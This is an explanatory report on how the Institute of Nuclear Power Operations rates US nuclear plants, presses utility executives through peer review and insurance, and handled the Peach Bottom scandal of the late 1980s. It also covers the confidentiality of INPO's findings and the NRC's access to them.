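A chief executive whose company also runs coal plants and power lines may not know how serious a list of findings is. A single number makes this clearer, and INPO says utility managers wanted to know more precisely how their plants measured up.

INPO began rating plants in 1983. According to its 2007 report, INPO prepared a set of indicators for its 1983 workshop for chief executives, including an overall assessment of each plant. The assessment drew on INPO's evaluations and the judgement of its team managers and senior staff. The board then approved making an assessment after every evaluation and giving it privately to the chief executive at the exit meeting. INPO later added ratings from 1 to 5, where a 5 means that the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced.

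INPO last gave a plant a 5, the bottom grade, in the late 1980s, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and reported in January 2011. That may be why some descriptions of the scale stop at 4. At the time of the report, about 40 per cent of the ratings were 1s, 40 to 50 per cent were 2s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. The country had 66 nuclear sites, so roughly seven to ten would have had a 3 or a 4. The commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO can't order one, so presumably the owner would have to agree to it or the NRC would have to order it.

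INPO says the number of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed fairly constant while its standards have risen. If so, a plant has to keep improving to keep its rating. But an outsider can't tell whether INPO is raising its standards or grading on a curve, because it publishes neither the ratings nor the reasons for them.

It's also unclear how much the numerical ratings still matter. Place described the four monitoring categories in his 2026 interview with Gallier but didn't mention the ratings. INPO may still use them, but the most detailed public accounts of how it does so are about fifteen years old.

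### In front of the other chief executives

INPO holds a conference every year for chief executives, where its president takes them into a private room, without their staff, and shows them the rating of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Later, at a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer told the oil-spill commission that a 1 was like an Academy Award.

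*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reproduces one chief executive's description of the meeting, which he gave to Rees. Pate, then INPO's president, showed the ratings on slides, with the best first. The executives with 1s smiled, the ones with 2s were fairly pleased, and the ones with 3s just sat there. By the time the group had discussed the problems of the 4s and 5s, the executives responsible were very uneasy. The chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". He thought it worked because people who have fought their way to the top of a big utility have large egos and hate to look like poor performers.

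INPO used to send its evaluation reports to the whole industry. Because this encouraged tactful wording, it now gives each report only to the plant's owner and shows the other chief executives just the rating, though they can still ask questions. A 2010 Claims Journal article describes attendance at the chief executives' meeting as mandatory. It quotes Jim von Suskil, a vice president of NRG Energy, who said that the others really challenge a chief executive with a poor plant about what the company has done and how it will improve.

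The same article suggests that the meeting affects what chief executives pay attention to for the rest of the year. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, which had dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal units in Ohio. He added that if INPO's chief executive phoned, you called back immediately. These are flattering accounts from people inside the industry, at a time when INPO was explaining itself to the oil-spill commission. But Morris's remark about his coal units is believable, since it wasn't especially flattering to him.

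### From help to sanctions

A plant with a poor rating usually gets help before anybody mentions sanctions. INPO checks more often whether the plant is carrying out its promised repairs and reforms, and it can arrange for staff from other plants to assist. Another company's chief executive may also offer to lend people. This help puts pressure on the plant, because experienced visitors from another company will notice if nothing changes.

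INPO's board has approved a special procedure for members that ignore INPO's programmes, refuse to deal with a significant safety problem, keep performing badly, or have training programmes that are on probation or have lost their accreditation. INPO's chief executive first raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the utility's board. If the utility still doesn't respond, INPO can suspend its membership.

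The table lists all of INPO's measures, roughly in order of severity. Only the suspension and the two approaches to the utility's leaders belong to the special procedure. INPO can use the others alongside them, and it may have to go to the NRC at any stage.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings and a rating | Every full evaluation | The plant's managers and the utility's chief executive; the insurer can read them at INPO's office |
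| Disclosure of the rating at the chief executives' meeting | Routine, every year; a 4 requires an explanation | The chief executives of the other utilities |
| Closer monitoring, extra visits and borrowed experts | Poor or declining performance | The plant's managers and any utility that lends staff |
| Approach to the utility's chief executive | Resistance, an unresolved safety problem, persistently poor performance or trouble with accreditation | The chief executive |
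| Approach to the utility's board | The chief executive has not resolved the problem | The utility's directors |
| Suspension of membership | The utility still does not respond | The insurer, which the utility must notify |
| Warning to the NRC | A serious problem at a plant, or a defect that federal rules require someone to report | The NRC |

INPO can go to the owner's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. It showed it was willing to do so at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose owner lost several top executives in 1988 after harsh criticism from INPO. Taylor and Wolak write that INPO has also pressed owners on several occasions to shut down a plant or delay starting one up.

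Suspension is more useful as a threat than as a punishment, because INPO would be cutting ties with the operator it was most worried about. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended an operator, which could mean that milder measures had always worked or that INPO was reluctant to suspend one.

INPO prefers to leave contact with the NRC to the utility. When its staff find something the utility may have to report, they tell the utility's managers, who evaluate it and make any report. But if federal rules require a report and the utility hasn't made one, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC hears about it. According to the oil-spill commission, INPO also notifies the NRC when it discovers serious problems at a plant. Even a chief executive who doesn't care what INPO thinks has to take that seriously, because the NRC can close the plant.

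### The insurer that reads the ratings

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that the utilities were setting up alongside INPO, is owned by the companies it insures. It covers damage to their plants, decontamination and losses from interrupted power output, while a separate federal scheme covers harm to the public. The ratings agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019), said that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the US", so an operator that lost its cover would struggle to replace it.

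INPO's founders postponed linking insurance to membership, but the link now exists. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) says that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. The oil-spill commission describes a slightly looser rule, under which an operator must either be an active INPO member or promptly tell NEIL that it has left and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No operator had ever tried the second option. The commission thought that if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss whether to cancel that operator's insurance.

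NEIL also uses INPO's evaluations to set prices, charging sites with top ratings less than sites with lower ones. NEIL's members have authorised INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports and other data. NEIL's staff visit INPO's office at least once a year to review the ratings, but they don't get copies. They look for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. NEIL doesn't depend entirely on INPO, since it has its own panel of nuclear engineers who work on preventing losses, as Captive International reports.

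The size of the discount isn't public, but NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2006) for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant near the Gulf coast, lists a premium of $1,963,000 for the year from October 2006. This was only for the plant's primary cover, and INPO's rating of the plant is confidential, so the figure can't show how much a better rating would have saved.

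Even so, the premium was small compared with the value of the electricity. Taylor and Wolak put the variable cost of nuclear power at around $15 a megawatt-hour and the average wholesale price in most American markets at $50 to $60. At those prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $840,000 to $1.1 million a day above its variable costs, so two days' output would pay for the whole policy. The oil-spill commission believed that insurance gave utilities a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations. The threat of losing cover probably does, but a discount on a premium of this size is unlikely to change how a company runs a reactor.

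After large losses, NEIL can charge members an extra premium of up to ten times their annual premium, although it has never done so. If the same multiple applied in 2006, South Texas could have owed almost $20 million on this policy alone because of damage at another member's plant.

### What an embarrassed chief executive can change

An embarrassed chief executive can use his power over budgets and managers, or ask another utility for help. These measures suit some of the problems that INPO associates with a rating of 3 or 4, such as widespread equipment faults and leaders who don't set high standards. Others on INPO's list, such as a weak habit of self-criticism, take longer to fix and are hard to solve with money. An executive who mainly wants a better rating by next November may be tempted to spend on whatever produces visible results soonest.

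Owners also weigh shame against profit. Taylor and Wolak worry about those who sell their power in wholesale markets, where prices can rise steeply when supplies are short. In Texas, prices reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn nearly $3 million in an hour, more than the South Texas plant had paid for a year of primary insurance. An owner could be tempted to keep running a reactor with a possible safety problem until the price fell. A utility with regulated prices would have much less to gain from taking that risk.

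Some chief executives may not be ashamed. One who thinks INPO is wrong, or who is about to retire, can sit through an unpleasant meeting once a year. INPO then needs help from the directors, the insurer or the NRC, and that can take a long time to get results. At Peach Bottom, the executives left more than three years after INPO first reported pervasive problems.

There are also fewer companies to apply pressure. The number operating American reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 in 2012, according to Taylor and Wolak, and the largest, Exelon, produced roughly a fifth of the country's nuclear electricity. Exelon should be keener to press the others to improve, because a company that size has more to lose from an accident anywhere. But the others may find it awkward to press Exelon, which also pays a large share of INPO's dues.

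### Do plants prepare for the inspection?

When a rating affects a company's insurance costs and its chief executive's standing, managers have a reason to pursue the rating for its own sake. Linking their bonuses to it would add to that incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics of insurers as private regulators have found cases where insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. An operator could do either before an INPO visit because it knows when the team is coming.

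Some preparation for an evaluation is harmless or even useful, such as repairing leaking valves because the evaluators are due next month. It's worse if managers send extra supervisors into the field for two weeks, or postpone a difficult job until the evaluators have gone, because the team will then judge the plant by work that isn't typical.

INPO puts pressure on a poorly run plant partly through the way it evaluates. It discourages box-ticking, and its reports aren't checklists, so a plant can't prepare by working through a list of requirements the week before an evaluation.

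INPO also monitors plants continuously between visits, and it began extending this monitoring to foreign plants in 2017, according to WANO (2017). Place told Gallier that all the plants his organisation follows, including those abroad, have reported the same data for about three years, which makes them easier to compare. A plant that improves its practices only for visits would also have to keep its figures looking good for the rest of the two years.

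This makes a temporary clean-up less useful, but much of the data comes from the plants. INPO's ten-year strategy, launched in 2020, aims among other things to halve the number of "consequential events", which INPO considers precursors to more serious ones. Place says that the industry has beaten its target every year. That may well be real progress, but staff have more discretion over how they describe a near miss than a scram, which is hard to conceal, and a falling count is less convincing if they have a reason to leave things out.

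The evaluators might also be too generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and longtime critic of nuclear safety, has argued that INPO sometimes inspects without enough rigour or scepticism, and has asked whether taking the industry's money compromises its impartiality. NEIL is a partial safeguard, because if INPO overrates a bad plant, NEIL charges too little to insure it and NEIL's members pay for the damage.

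## What happened at Peach Bottom?

Peach Bottom stands on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, near the Maryland border. In the 1980s, Philadelphia Electric ran its two large reactors and shared ownership of them with three other utilities. INPO's dealings with the company are unusually well documented because Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988 and attached INPO's earlier reports and correspondence. A copy of the letter and its attachments is now in the NRC's public files. Pate was arguing a case against the company's managers, so his commentary isn't neutral. But he and his staff wrote many of the attachments before the scandal, when they couldn't have known how it would end.

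### Two years of warnings

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time in December 1984 and found that its performance was declining. Many of the problems were old. INPO told the chief executive, James Lee Everett, and his chief operating officer, John Austin, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. The plant's managers were reluctant to be strict because they expected their superiors to overturn their decisions.

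The next team came in December 1985, earlier than normal because INPO was worried. It recorded 431 shortfalls, of which 141 involved the way people did their jobs. One control-room supervisor who had just taken over a shift thought a pump was out of service when it wasn't. Some staff who worked outside the control room were reading unauthorised material on duty. INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5, the lowest possible rating. It had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three others had done as badly.

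Peach Bottom's rating of 5 didn't automatically trigger a shutdown. In the 1980s, INPO would ask a company to shut a plant down only if it thought the margin of safety was no longer adequate, and Peach Bottom stayed open for nearly 15 months after getting the rating.

The exit meeting on 7 January 1986 went badly. The company's managers had studied the findings and successfully challenged four or five of them, which took up much of the discussion. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that the managers were using their expertise to defend the status quo. He pointed out that Peach Bottom would still have far more observations than most plants even if a fifth of its 431 were wrong. He thought nothing would change until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change.

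Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response. He said his managers had raised their objections to help INPO improve its inspections. But he accepted that Peach Bottom's management needed significant improvement, and he promised not to rest until INPO rated the plant among the best.

The company made some effort to keep this promise. It had drawn up an improvement programme in 1985, and it produced a larger one after meeting NRC officials in August 1986. It put the manager of Limerick, its newer and better-rated plant, in charge of both plants. However, INPO kept finding the same habits. In December 1983 it had warned its members about crews who moved control rods incorrectly, which can damage the fuel. A crew at Peach Bottom made a similar mistake in March 1986. An INPO visitor learned that the training coordinator had added INPO's later report on the subject to the control-room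 operators' required reading list, and that the operations engineer had removed it. The visitor didn't think training was a major cause of the mistake, since the plant's courses had covered the subject a few months earlier.

A small INPO team checked on the plant's progress in April 1986. The team saw a shift technical adviser kick a control-room operator behind the knee while the operator was in charge of a running reactor. On another occasion, the adviser threw a pad of paper at him. The supervisors did not reprimand the adviser. Pate sent the team's notes to Everett in May.

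The NRC was coming to similar conclusions. In June 1986 it criticised the management's defensive attitude and a sense of complacency at the plant. It also issued a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed staff. NRC records show that the agency's top staff official wrote to Everett to emphasise the point. In early November that official and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, met Everett privately.

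INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and raised its rating to 4 because some areas had improved. The evaluators were still concerned about supervision. They attributed 20 events in the previous 22 months to inadequate guidance and oversight of the plant's operating staff.

### The shutdown

In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric, the reactors' manufacturer, to work alongside the shifts and make the crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when this didn't help, they told the NRC.

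On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that some control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It blamed the crews, and also plant and corporate management for failing to identify and correct the problem.

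Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo)*, told the NRC's commissioners that investigators had confirmed the basic allegations early on. Control-room operators had at times slept, played video games, read material unrelated to their work or left the control area unattended. The company's own investigators heard more serious allegations in interviews, including that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that only one person had once been there while the reactors were producing power. There were also reports of rubber-band fights and of a crew that kept a General Electric engineer away from the controls.

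### INPO rejects the recovery plan

In April 1987, at Everett's request, INPO set up a panel to advise the company on its recovery. Four members were managers from other utilities and the fifth came from INPO. But the company sent its plan to the NRC on 7 August without properly reviewing it with the panel.

The company traced most of the trouble to the plant and faulted its head office only for being slow to recognise it. It planned to retrain the control-room operators, have independent psychologists assess them, and post a quality-control inspector on every shift to watch them.

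Pate told the board's committee on 28 August that the company was blaming the wrong people. He had observed crews at every commercial light-water plant in the country, and thought they were similar everywhere in their ability and their desire to take pride in their work. If the crews at Peach Bottom behaved so much worse, he reasoned, the cause must be how the company managed them. He expected the crews to ask why nobody was giving their managers psychological tests. He thought the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that any improvements probably wouldn't last.

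The company's best counterargument was that the same executives were running a good plant at Limerick, so head office could not be at fault. Pate replied that Limerick was the exception, because experienced utilities staffed their new plants with their most proven people and those plants always did well. This is plausible, but the company would have found it hard to disprove, since Pate could also have blamed head office if Limerick had done badly.

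Austin also told Pate, on 10 September, that the company's consultants had studied the matter and found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in head office, and that he had clearly said so to the company weeks before. Pate took the contradiction as another sign that the executives couldn't or wouldn't face the problem, though he didn't accuse either man of lying.

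A senior NRC official telephoned a member of the panel that day with much the same complaint about the plan. On 14 September, Everett and Austin presented the plan to the NRC's commissioners in public. Zech told them that their corporate management problems were as serious as those at the plant, and that he was nowhere near ready to let it restart. A spokesman called this the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin told a panel member that the meeting had gone about as expected.

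INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest category. The company announced a reorganisation on 9 October. At the exit meeting on 29 October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. Pate thought the question set the wrong tone and that moving the same managers into new jobs would solve very little.

In November and early December, INPO heard that the crews had behaved worse than the company had admitted. Austin refused to let INPO read the company's interviews, but gave in on 7 December after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. An INPO manager read the interviews at the company's headquarters three days later.

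### The letter and the departures

On 11 January 1988, Pate bypassed the executives and wrote directly to the directors. He called the crews' behaviour and the breakdown in management "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company had removed shift superintendents, control-room operators and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, but nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He warned that staff at other plants would conclude that the crews were scapegoats.

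The company was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations, but Pate told the directors that one new executive wouldn't be enough. He blamed the chief executive's office for a damaging relationship with the employees' association, and he wanted those responsible for the wider failure to be held accountable. He didn't name anyone who should go, but the directors almost certainly understood whom he meant.

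Pate enclosed a copy of the letter for every director. He also asked the company to give it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior officials, including Zech. The company sent it to the NRC on 29 January. In the covering letter, the company claimed that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but said that Everett, Austin and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility for their inadequate response to the earlier criticism.

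Austin resigned on 3 February, after the letter became public, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* compiled by TMI-Alert, a campaign group critical of the company. In an open letter to employees that month, Everett wrote that the plant's leadership and culture could not be addressed in isolation, which was close to what INPO had been telling him for years. Everett's letter is printed in Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*.

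On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting on 13 April. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) names his successor as Joseph Paquette, who was returning after two years at another utility. Corbin McNeill, who had been on loan from Public Service Electric and Gas, one of the plant's co-owners, joined Philadelphia Electric permanently and took charge of nuclear operations.

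Pate asked the company in writing to give the January letter to the NRC, and the company did. His request put pressure on the two executives, because it would have been difficult for them to refuse once the directors knew about it. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of the executives by leaking damning information to the NRC, but the January letter was not leaked.

INPO may also have talked to the NRC privately before then. When a trade newsletter asked in September 1987 whether INPO had shared its Peach Bottom findings with the NRC, an INPO spokeswoman declined to comment. It is also unclear how the January letter became public. "Orchestrated" is closer to the truth, but it overstates INPO's role, since by then the NRC had kept both reactors shut for ten months.

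### The restart

In August 1988 the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the agency's history, and the company decided not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 of the reactor operators, according to TMI-Alert. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the total cost to the company at about $250 million, including replacement power, changes to the plant and its share of the fine.

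NRC commissioner James Curtiss visited Peach Bottom in March 1989. A memo about his visit, filed with Stello's paper, lists changes in management from the shift managers up to the chief executive. About half the new managers came from outside the company, which had also begun to promote people for performance instead of seniority. The inspectors saw no significant obstacle to a restart, though they thought it would take time to change employees' attitudes. Curtiss worried that four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months, just as the reactors were returning to service.

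The commissioners voted in April to let the plant restart. Unit 2 stayed shut until 22 May 1989 and Unit 3 until 11 December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

### Did peer review work?

The case for INPO is that it saw early that the trouble began at head office, and kept saying so until the board changed the company's leadership. The company had been ready to discipline the crews and leave its top executives in place. INPO also objected to the recovery plan before the NRC's commissioners considered it.

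Zech had publicly told the executives that their leadership was part of the problem, and some of the trade newsletter's sources wondered at the time whether he wanted them to lose their jobs. There is no sign that the NRC formally demanded any resignations, but it would be an exaggeration to say that INPO forced out leaders whom the NRC was content to keep. INPO's main contribution was to tell the directors bluntly that the leadership was part of the problem.

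INPO's defenders also have to explain why so little happened in 1986. Everett received the lowest rating and a personal warning from Pate that January, and two years later he was still in charge. The main change by 1988 was that the NRC had closed the plant. TMI-Alert cites a newspaper report that replacement electricity was costing the company an extra $5 million a month, and only the NRC could end that expense. While the reactors were running, Everett could dispute INPO's findings at little expense to the company. After the NRC's order, each rejected plan prolonged the shutdown. INPO was right about what the company needed to change, but it probably couldn't have forced those changes without the NRC.

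The case against INPO is that it knew about serious problems for more than two years while the plant's neighbours had no idea it had given the plant its worst rating. But secrecy can't fully explain the delay, because the NRC openly criticised and fined the company in 1986. According to TMI-Alert, the NRC also told a congressional committee that July that Peach Bottom was one of the country's ten most hazardous plants. The company still didn't fix its problems. Publishing INPO's findings in 1986 might have had some effect, since Austin resigned less than a month after Pate wrote a letter that soon became public, if TMI-Alert's account is right. It's hard to be sure, because by 1988 the shutdown had already made Austin's position much weaker.

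INPO's evaluators had seen horseplay and poor supervision, but General Electric engineers exposed the sleeping. People are less likely to doze off in front of a visiting inspector than in front of somebody who works with them every night. Yet Pate's letter advised the company to minimise monitoring by people outside the normal chain of command, saying this undermined the managers in charge. He thought the engineers' presence had probably made the crews behave worse. He may have been right, but if the company had followed his advice in 1986, the NRC might not have found out about the sleeping in March 1987. INPO had just raised the plant's rating and wasn't planning another full evaluation until that autumn.

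## Why are INPO's findings confidential, and what does the NRC see?

People living near an American reactor today cannot look up its INPO rating, and neither could Peach Bottom's neighbours in 1986. INPO shares its findings with the utility and the insurer, and it lets the NRC read some of them on conditions the two organisations have been negotiating since the early 1980s.

### The argument for secrecy

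An INPO evaluation depends on people disclosing problems they could easily hide. For example, a mechanic has to admit that he skips paperwork, the visiting engineers have to report that the plant's supervisors tolerate it, and the chief executive has to accept a poor rating in front of his peers without arguing. INPO believes they would all be more guarded if the results could end up in a newspaper, a courtroom or a shareholders' meeting.

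INPO officials told federal auditors that publishing its findings would make staff less candid, both at the plant concerned and at others that INPO visited later (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). They said a utility that had to answer in public for its shortcomings would become defensive and might do only what the law required. They also pointed out that INPO's reports mainly list where a plant falls short of excellence, and that a reader who didn't know this could mistake possible improvements at a good plant for dangers.

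INPO stopped sending its reports to the whole industry because of their tactful wording, which is some evidence that readers affect what evaluators write. If evaluators softened their language for other utilities, they would probably soften it more for the press. The rest of the case for confidentiality relies mostly on INPO's word. Peach Bottom's executives disputed the findings even in private, so confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a company will accept criticism. They would presumably have fought harder in public, though, and brought in lawyers.

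The argument for confidentiality is also stronger for some documents than for others. If INPO published its interview notes, mechanics would stop talking to its evaluators. A plant's rating from 1 to 5 doesn't reveal who said what, so the need to keep it secret is less obvious. One answer is that executives would fight the rating hardest, and that a team might hesitate to give a plant a 4 if it knew the rating would be on the local news. That is plausible, but nobody can test it while INPO keeps every rating secret.

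### The argument against it

The public can read the NRC's own inspection reports and the reports of significant events that utilities must send the agency. The public doesn't see INPO's judgement of a plant's management, and management was the main problem at Peach Bottom. A family deciding whether to move near a reactor might want to know that judgement, and so might a state official deciding whether customers should pay for a utility's repairs. GAO found that even the insurers covering the utilities' liability didn't receive the evaluation reports.

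Outsiders can't judge INPO either, because they can't see its ratings. Researchers can't compare the ratings with each plant's later accidents and shutdowns to find out whether they mean much, or check whether INPO is gentler with the large companies that pay most of its dues. The public therefore has to trust the word of a body that the industry funds.

Secrecy causes a different problem for the NRC, which has to justify its decisions in public. If it fined a utility because of an INPO report, the utility would want to contest the evidence in a hearing, and the report would probably soon become public. If it inspected a plant less because INPO's reports were reassuring, outsiders could not check whether the reports justified that decision.

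### What NRC staff can read

The NRC and INPO describe their relationship in a memorandum of agreement. The current version dates from 1 December 2022, according to the NRC notice for a meeting with INPO in August 2026. An earlier version, NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), gives the terms in detail. The two sides amended it in 2010 to update the name of one of INPO's products, and later revisions may have changed some of the terms.

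The 2007 agreement was not legally binding. The NRC could depart from it when its duties required it, although it promised to warn INPO first if practical. INPO expected its members to let NRC inspectors and managers read evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers could also read them at INPO's office in Atlanta.

NRC staff who read INPO's evaluation documents were not supposed to take possession of them, copy them for colleagues or use them as a basis for regulatory action, according to an August 1990 NRC field policy quoted by GAO. The NRC wrote the policy after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports. The NRC first answered that it didn't need to read every INPO document because utilities already had to report serious problems, but it then decided that reading all the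 evaluations would be prudent.

Under the 1990 policy, the senior resident inspector had to read each evaluation promptly and record that he had done so. He also had to check whether INPO's results broadly agreed with the NRC's, and whether the utility had reported every significant safety issue INPO had found.

The table shows what the NRC could see under the 1990 policy and the amended 2007 agreement.

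| INPO material | How the NRC gets it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant evaluation reports | Staff read them at the plant or in Atlanta, without keeping copies | No |
| Reports on the accreditation of training | Staff read them at the plant or in Atlanta | No |
| Reports on operating experience | INPO sends the final versions, and the NRC puts them on its internal network | No |
| Performance indicators for individual plants | INPO provides them on request | No, except for radiation exposure |
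| Monthly data on output and shutdowns | INPO sends them every quarter | Yes, since the NRC can use them without restriction |
| Standards for accrediting training | INPO sends updated copies | Yes |

The rule against keeping copies also limits what the public can request. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act doesn't apply to a private body such as INPO. A report that an NRC inspector reads at the plant and hands back does not normally become an NRC record. The rule is probably inconvenient for the NRC too, since an inspector who wants to know what INPO found four years ago has to ask the plant for the old report.

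Some early evaluations did reach the NRC's files. The NRC's public library now includes INPO's evaluations of Browns Ferry in Alabama (1982) and Hatch in Georgia (1983). Both are in a package that NRC (2020) lists as a response to a freedom of information request.

### If INPO finds something dangerous

The 2007 agreement didn't expressly require INPO to tell the NRC about a dangerous finding from an evaluation. INPO did agree to hold periodic conference calls to report events it had judged significant when screening operating experience. Each side also promised to take "appropriate and timely steps" to release restricted information once it had verified the information and found it important to a major safety conclusion. However, the agreement called only for their best efforts.

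The legal duty to report a hazard falls mainly on the utility, though INPO has said it will intervene if the utility does not report it. The resident inspector may also learn of the problem from INPO's report, but the final version can arrive a month or more after the evaluators leave, a long delay if the hazard is serious.

The NRC promised to limit its use of what it read. It would pursue correction of an INPO finding only if the finding involved a significant safety problem and the NRC had no other reasonable way to do its job. If an evaluation led a utility to discover that it was breaking a federal rule, the NRC would treat the violation as one the utility had found itself, which generally counts in the utility's favour. This makes it less risky for a utility to be frank with INPO.

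In practice, the NRC rarely used the reports. Its staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors usually already knew about the significant problems. When GAO asked for examples of the NRC following up on a safety concern after an inspector read an evaluation, the staff couldn't think of any.

### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

The NRC does keep INPO's reports on operating experience, and an advocacy group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued for them after the NRC refused to release them. According to an opinion from the middle of the case, reproduced in vLex's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, INPO had shared the reports with the NRC since 1982, and in 1984 the NRC withheld them as confidential commercial information. Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains that INPO had provided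 them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC wouldn't release them without INPO's consent.

The case concerned Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from others. Since 1974, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had used a test from the *National Parks* case to decide what counted as confidential. An agency could withhold information if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it.

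The NRC won in the district court, lost that judgment on appeal and won again in March 1990. According to GAO, the district court accepted that the NRC would be less efficient and effective if it couldn't keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. A panel of appeal judges ruled in April 1991, but the full court set that judgment aside and decided to hear the case itself.

The full court ruled for the NRC on 21 August 1992. It kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies are required to submit but, as the Justice Department explains, created a much simpler test for information they submit voluntarily. An agency can withhold such information if the company doesn't customarily release it to the public. The reports met this test easily because INPO had never made a practice of publishing them.

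The decision raised the worry that an agency and an industry could keep almost any information secret by agreeing that the industry would provide it voluntarily. The court replied that the Act doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993.

In 2019 the Supreme Court made such information easier to withhold. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm because it found no such requirement in the wording of the Act. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.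 The Court did not decide whether such an assurance is always necessary.

The 1992 decision already protected INPO's reports from disclosure, so *Argus Leader* changed little for them immediately. It would matter more if the NRC ordered utilities to hand over their evaluations. Before 2019, the NRC would have had to defend the secrecy of those evaluations under the stricter test for required information. Now it could probably demand copies, promise to keep them private and refuse to release them. Utilities would still dislike having their regulator keep a record of their faults, but they would have less reason than before to object that the public could request it.

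In a licensing hearing, a utility has to disclose INPO's findings if they are relevant to a safety issue that an opponent has raised, and the opponent may be able to subpoena INPO. But it's hard for opponents to raise an issue they don't know about. NRC staff told GAO that they didn't know of any hearing in which an opponent had contested a safety issue covered by an INPO report.

### Who checks the training?

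The NRC openly relies on INPO for training by accepting INPO's accreditation as one way for a utility to meet the federal training rule. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now works as a consultant, as saying that the NRC has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO in this area.

The NRC has kept some oversight of accreditation. Under the 2007 agreement, it could nominate outsiders to the board that decides on accreditation, and its staff could attend some of the board's meetings, though not the private deliberations. It also planned to send an observer to at least one accreditation visit a year. If the board put a programme on probation, the NRC would let the utility fix the weaknesses under INPO's supervision. Probation didn't end the utility's accreditation, but the NRC would ask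 the utility to report any change in its status promptly.

The NRC still examines control-room operators before it licenses them. If an accredited course were poor, its candidates might fail, and the NRC would find out without reading anything from INPO. Mechanics and chemistry technicians don't take a federal licensing exam, so the NRC has to look for poor training in its inspections and in reports of mistakes at the plants. If it inspects less, it will depend more on INPO to notice when their training is poor.

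### What the auditors found

GAO carried out its review between June 1990 and February 1991 at the request of two members of Congress, who feared that the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of conducting inspections, and it concluded that the NRC's relationship with INPO complied with federal laws on open government.

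But GAO also found that the NRC had made this kind of substitution before. In the early 1980s, the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed. It carried out ten of these inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was making similar evaluations. The decision was reasonable, since NRC staff had accompanied INPO's teams and thought their evaluations were more comprehensive than the NRC's own. But the NRC inspections were also meant to judge how effective INPO was, so cutting them left the NRC with less information about the body it was starting to rely on.

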